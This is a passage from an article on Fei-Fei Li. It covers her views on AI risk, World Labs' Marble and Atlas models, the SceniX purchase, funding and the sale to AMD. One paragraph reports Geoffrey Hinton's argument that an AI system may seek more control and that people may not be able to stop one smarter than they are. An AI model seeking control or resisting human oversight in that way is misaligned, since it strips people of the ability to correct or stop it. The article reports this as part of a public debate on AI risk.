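She also often says that AI has no values apart from ours: "Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). In 2018 she credited the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor and concluded that however autonomous the technology becomes, "its impact on the world will always be our responsibility."

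Li's remarks were sharper in 2026. In an interview for Bloomberg's *The Circuit*, described in Chinese by 小小 (2026) in *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕*, she criticized Silicon Valley's talk of human extinction and of AI ruling over people. She thought it distracted from real policy work, and said that anyone who claims to know best what is good for humanity is dangerous. But she didn't put the public's fear down to ignorance. She said people gain dignity and control over their lives when AI helps them do something new, and lose both when it is about to take their jobs. She sometimes blames herself for not having communicated with the public well enough.

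Geoffrey Hinton, who co-created AlexNet and was one of HAI's first distinguished fellows, estimated in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity within thirty years. He argues that gaining more control will be useful to a system pursuing almost any goal, and that people may not be able to stop a system much more intelligent than they are. He publicly supported SB 1047 the same week Li opposed it. In August 2025 he suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care for people even after it became more powerful than them. Li told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the problem, and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency.

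The two agree on many things, including that AI is already doing harm and that governments should regulate it, but they disagree about whether it will remain a tool. Li's remark about human values correctly describes where a system's values come from and is a good reason to hold developers responsible, though it doesn't show that a system will do what its developers want. For example, the prejudice in ImageNet's labels for people came from humans, but Li's team didn't intend to teach it to a program.

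In *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese transcript of her conversation with Dawn Nakagawa of the Berggruen Institute, Li also says she has seen no clear evidence that any model has human-like awareness, and that mathematics can explain what today's models do. Hinton's argument would still hold even if she is right, because a chess program can pursue a win without being aware of anything.

They also differ on how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Li wants policy to follow what scientists have established, while Hinton thinks the first clear proof of danger could be an irreversible disaster. The California report is closer to Hinton's view than the Paris slogan is. In the remarks above, Li objects mainly to the effect of extinction talk on public debate. She may be right about that, but it isn't evidence about how likely extinction is.

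Li told Nakagawa that she is uncomfortable when people say AI will "replace" humans and would rather they spoke of AI enhancing people. She described AI, or at least what she hopes it will be, as a means to a good society in which everyone can flourish. Her forecasts are less optimistic than that hope. In 2018 she told Congress that "some degree of labor disruption is inevitable" and called for retraining, and in 2026 she told Nuwer that software engineering had been "completely disrupted by AI" and that parts of research would follow.

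She doesn't expect the market to fix this by itself. In 虎嗅网's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese transcript of an interview with the historian Stephen Kotkin, she says that higher productivity doesn't automatically lead to shared prosperity. She says it pains her most that teachers are being left behind. She proposes more public money for schools, universities and the rest of the public sector. That could help people adapt, but it wouldn't stop an employer from choosing the kind of AI that replaces them.

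### UN board, memoir and honors

- **2020:** The National Academy of Engineering elected Li for building large collections of data for machine learning and visual understanding. The National Academy of Medicine elected her the same year. Her medical research includes sensors that monitor patient care.
- **2021:** The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected her.
- **August 2023:** The United Nations named her to its new Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the secretary-general on developments in science and technology. In December 2024 she also briefed the UN Security Council, where she called for public-sector leadership, international cooperation and policy based on evidence.
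- **November 2023:** She published *The Worlds I See*, a memoir that combines her own story with a history of modern AI.
- **December 2024:** She shared the $3 million VinFuture Grand Prize, from a Vietnamese foundation, with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The prize was for advances in deep learning, and Li's contribution was ImageNet.
- **2025:** She was one of seven winners of Britain's Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, which honored the algorithms, chips and data behind modern machine learning. Li again represented the data.

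Hoover Institution's *Fei-Fei Li On Curiosity, Audacity, And The Quest For Artificial Intelligence* also lists honorary doctorates from Yale and Harvey Mudd College.

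## World Labs and the sale to AMD

In 2024, while on partial leave from Stanford, Li co-founded World Labs with Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall. Johnson had been her doctoral student before he taught at the University of Michigan and worked at Meta. Mildenhall was a lead author of the 2020 paper on neural radiance fields, a method for learning a 3D scene from ordinary photographs. Lassner had worked on rendering such scenes quickly. The founders set out to build world models with what Li calls spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space.

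### Is language enough?

Li wrote in 2026 that the founders of World Labs had started from the belief that "language alone isn't sufficient for model development" (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li's physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion*). She added that the universe is made of real things, not words.

The reasoning is that people write down only a small part of what they know about space. A recipe includes the instruction to put a pan on the stove, but not how far the handle sticks out or what happens if a sleeve catches it. A model trained on every recipe could describe cooking well and still be unable to determine where to put a robot's hand. Images, video and 3D scans contain much more of this spatial information.

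This is a good argument against learning only from text, but many leading models now also train on pictures and video, and video shows the pan handles. The harder question for World Labs is whether a model can learn how 3D space works from enough text and video, without anyone building geometry into it.

There is some evidence that it can. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to Llama 2, a model trained on text, and used a linear formula to recover each place's rough latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity. In 2024 OpenAI reported that people and objects in videos from its Sora model kept a consistent 3D shape as the camera moved. OpenAI's researchers had not built any 3D rules into the model, and they attributed the effect to scale.

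Neither result settles the matter. Knowing roughly where Paris is on a map doesn't help anyone reach around a cup, and video models make physical mistakes, such as showing objects that grow or shrink for no reason. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, a 2026 paper, introduces WRBench, a benchmark for video models with a controllable camera, and reaches the conclusion in its title. But the mistakes of today's models are weak evidence about what larger ones will do. Scale has beaten hand-built structure before in Li's own field, when AlexNet outperformed hand-designed features.

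### Marble

World Labs released its first product, Marble, on November 12, 2025, after a two-month preview. Marble generates a 3D world that the user can explore from a text prompt, one or more pictures, a short video or a rough layout of boxes and walls. It must fill in whatever the input leaves out, so a user who supplies a single photograph of a kitchen has little control over what appears behind the camera.

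Marble generates a scene once and stores it as a file. An ordinary graphics program draws every view from that file, so objects stay the same when the viewer looks away and back, and a designer can take the scene into other software. A video model instead generates frames, so if the viewer looks behind a sofa and then turns back, the model has to generate the front of the sofa again, and the cushions may have changed.

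In Marble's most detailed format, a scene consists of a very large number of Gaussian splats, which are soft-edged, semitransparent blobs, each with its own position, size, shape and color. To show the scene from a given viewpoint, a program projects the blobs onto the screen and blends them in order of depth. Marble can also export triangle meshes, the surfaces most 3D software uses, including a crude version for calculating collisions.

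The drawback is that nothing in the stored scene moves. According to World Labs' *Marble* (2025), the product can film a scene and then add smoke or moving flames to the video, but the fire in the 3D file stays frozen. The company said it would work on interaction next. A few weeks later, in *What Comes After ChatGPT?* (Li, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), Li and Johnson said that current world models mainly lacked physics.

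### Atlas

World Labs announced a new model, Atlas, on September 1, 2026, and opened it to everyone on November 12.

| | Marble | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Text, images, short video, rough 3D layouts | Text, images, video, depth maps, exact camera positions |
| What comes out | A 3D scene as splats or meshes, and videos of it | Images, 360-degree panoramas, up to a minute of video, and 3D scenes as point clouds or splats |
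| Movement | Only in exported videos | Can show a filmed event from new angles, given footage from as few as three cameras |

The company had also tried the pure video route, a month before it released Marble. Its RTFM model of October 2025 generated each frame directly from earlier frames and had no explicit geometry, as Rubloff points out in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*. Atlas is a compromise. It generates images one after another, as a video model does, but every image is tied to a place in 3D space. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes the process:

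1. Each input image enters the model together with its camera pose, meaning where the camera stood and which way it pointed. The company calls the resulting collection a spatial context.
2. The user specifies a new camera pose.
3. Atlas starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by everything in the context, until it has an image of the view from there. It can generate a depth map, which gives the distance to each point, in the same way.
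4. The new view joins the context, and the next one has to fit with it.

Atlas makes a permanent scene by combining views and depth maps into a cloud of points, filling the gaps and converting the result to splats. Until then, consistency depends on what the network has learned and is not guaranteed. In that respect, Atlas is closer to the video models than Li's rhetoric about a different kind of AI might suggest.

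Atlas makes up less of a scene when the input photographs show more of it. In one demonstration, World Labs gave it a single ground-level photograph of a garden and asked for an aerial view. The output showed the garden accurately, but everything around it was invented. Adding a photograph of the cottage next door corrected the cottage, and adding a third, of the main house, made the whole scene accurate. A game designer may welcome the invented parts, but someone surveying a real building would need to know which walls appeared in the photographs.

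Zhang (2026) tried the public version for the Chinese technology site ifanr in *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城*. The public version accepts up to 64 images of a real place. New users get 10,000 free credits, enough for only two complete splat scenes. Zhang also uploaded a childlike drawing of houses, a tree and a winding path to a tool called Chisel. An AI agent turned the drawing into a plain 3D model, added doors and windows, and checked for pieces that floated or intersected. Atlas then supplied the finished appearance.

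According to Zhang's price list, the agent in Chisel runs on Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model from Google. That is awkward for Li's argument, because World Labs uses a model from the rival tradition to place the walls. It doesn't refute her argument, since Gemini learned from much more than text and the agent works inside 3D software, where it can find and repair its mistakes. But it suggests that general models already have a fair amount of usable spatial knowledge.

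### How Atlas compares with other models

World Labs tested how well Atlas follows camera instructions. In each trial, Atlas and a rival video model received the same picture and the same planned camera path of one to three standard film movements, such as a pan or a crane shot. Outside raters then judged which video followed the path better. They preferred Atlas to MiniMax H3 in 75 percent of votes, to Gemini Omni Flash in 81 percent, to Happy Horse 1.1 in 86 percent, to FLUX 3 in 93 percent and to Seedance 2.5 in 94 percent. Atlas's lead grew as the paths became more complicated.

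The comparison was uneven, though, because Atlas received the path as exact camera positions, while its rivals, which can't take those as input, got a description in words. World Labs concedes that better prompts might have helped some of them. The difference in input hardly matters to a director who wants a particular shot, since Atlas delivers it and the others often don't. But the result doesn't show whether the rivals model space less accurately or just received vaguer instructions.

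A second test is more informative on that point. Atlas and five open-source models built for 3D reconstruction received the same photographs and camera poses and had to work out the 3D position of every pixel. Atlas had an average relative error of 2.5 percent, against 2.9 percent for the best specialist, and came first on six of the seven data sets. World Labs ran this test too, including for the rival models. The margin is modest, but it is impressive for a general model to beat specialists at all.

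### SceniX and the shortage of robot data

Until mid-2026, World Labs' products were mainly useful to people making games, films and designs. On July 21, according to its *Research & Insights* list of posts, the company announced that it had bought SceniX, which builds simulations for training and testing robots. Yunzhu Li, a SceniX founder, is an assistant professor at Columbia University and was previously a postdoctoral researcher under Fei-Fei Li at Stanford.

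Fei-Fei Li and Yunzhu Li explained World Labs' purchase of SceniX in an interview that appears in Chinese in TMTPost's *World Labs收购SceniX后，李飞飞与李昀烛揭秘具身智能终局*. SceniX, Yunzhu Li's startup, had signed up as a Marble customer in the winter of 2025. Fei-Fei Li didn't know the account was his startup's until she phoned him.

SceniX was meant to address a shortage of data for training robots. Language models can learn from text on the internet, but there is no comparable store of robot experience. ImageNet had filled a similar gap for object recognition with pictures from the web, but pictures are not enough for a robot, which has to learn what happens when it pushes something.

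SceniX's method is called "real-to-sim-to-real". Engineers first record a real workplace, including how the objects in it respond to being moved, and build a digital copy. The robot practices in the copy, where engineers can change the objects and lighting and stage accidents that would be dangerous or rare in reality. The robot then works in the real workplace, and the data it collects there improves the next round. SceniX had expertise in simulation and robot hardware, but its reconstructions were expensive, and World Labs could make them from a few images.

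Yunzhu Li also gave the most concrete reason for preferring 3D scenes to video models. If a robot pushes a cup and the cup vanishes from the generated video, the robot gets the wrong feedback and can't learn what pushing does. A stored 3D scene prevents this, but it doesn't ensure that the cup slides or tips as a real one would, and a robot that practices with the wrong friction will learn the wrong push. Yunzhu Li seems to accept this limitation, since he wants a model between pure physics and pure data that improves with real experience.

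World Labs might go beyond simulation and build models that control robots. Fei-Fei Li said she did not rule this out. A simulation model takes in a scene and an action and predicts what the action will do, while a model that controls a robot would take in a scene and a goal and choose the action.

### Funding

World Labs announced its first $230 million in funding in September 2024. Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates and Radical Ventures were the lead investors, according to *Fortune*'s profile of Li. Coinlive reports that the money came in two rounds and that the investors included the venture arms of Nvidia and AMD. AMD joined in the second round, the Series B.

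In February 2026 the company raised another $1 billion. Autodesk, which makes design software, contributed $200 million of it, according to Telecomlive's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding*. AMD and Nvidia invested again, along with Fidelity, Emerson Collective and the Singaporean internet company Sea.

The two announcements add up to $1.23 billion. Oreskovic's lower figure of "roughly $1 billion" probably either rounds down the total or covers only the last funding round.

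### The sale to AMD

AMD was therefore a shareholder well before it became the buyer, and it was also a supplier. World Labs had been adapting its models to AMD's graphics chips since 2025, and AMD said in *Investing in World Labs* (March 2026) that the two companies would continue this work together. Li has called AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, a great friend.

The companies announced the sale on September 28, 2026. AMD agreed to pay $8.2 billion in stock, making this the second-largest acquisition in its history, according to *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B* (Lilly, 2026). The price was six to seven times what World Labs had raised. The deal closed on November 16, and Li became AMD's executive vice president and chief scientist, reporting to Su.

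Li's stated reason for the sale was hardware. She wrote that without "a focused hardware effort", AI is "hobbled in efficiency" and scale, and that for World Labs' purposes it "remains trapped in the digital world." Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) quotes a statement in which Su similarly said that AMD has to "optimize compute platforms and models together". The World Labs team is to keep developing its models while telling AMD's engineers what future models will require from a chip.

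This makes most sense for robots. A robot can't wait for a distant data center each time it reaches for something, so its model has to run fast on a small chip, and AMD makes chips for such devices. It is less clear what Atlas needs that other AI does not. World Labs says that Atlas consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which suit modern hardware, and that it can use the techniques that make language models cheaper to run. Money may have been a simpler motive. The company says its models improve with every increase in computing power, and it would have had to keep raising funds to buy more.

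AMD's shares barely moved in after-hours trading on the day of the announcement. In *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack*, Singal (2026) expected the deal to narrow Nvidia's lead only "a little". Nvidia already builds its own world models and works with companies such as Wayve, which uses such models for self-driving cars. Nvidia was also a shareholder in World Labs, so it presumably received some of the AMD stock.
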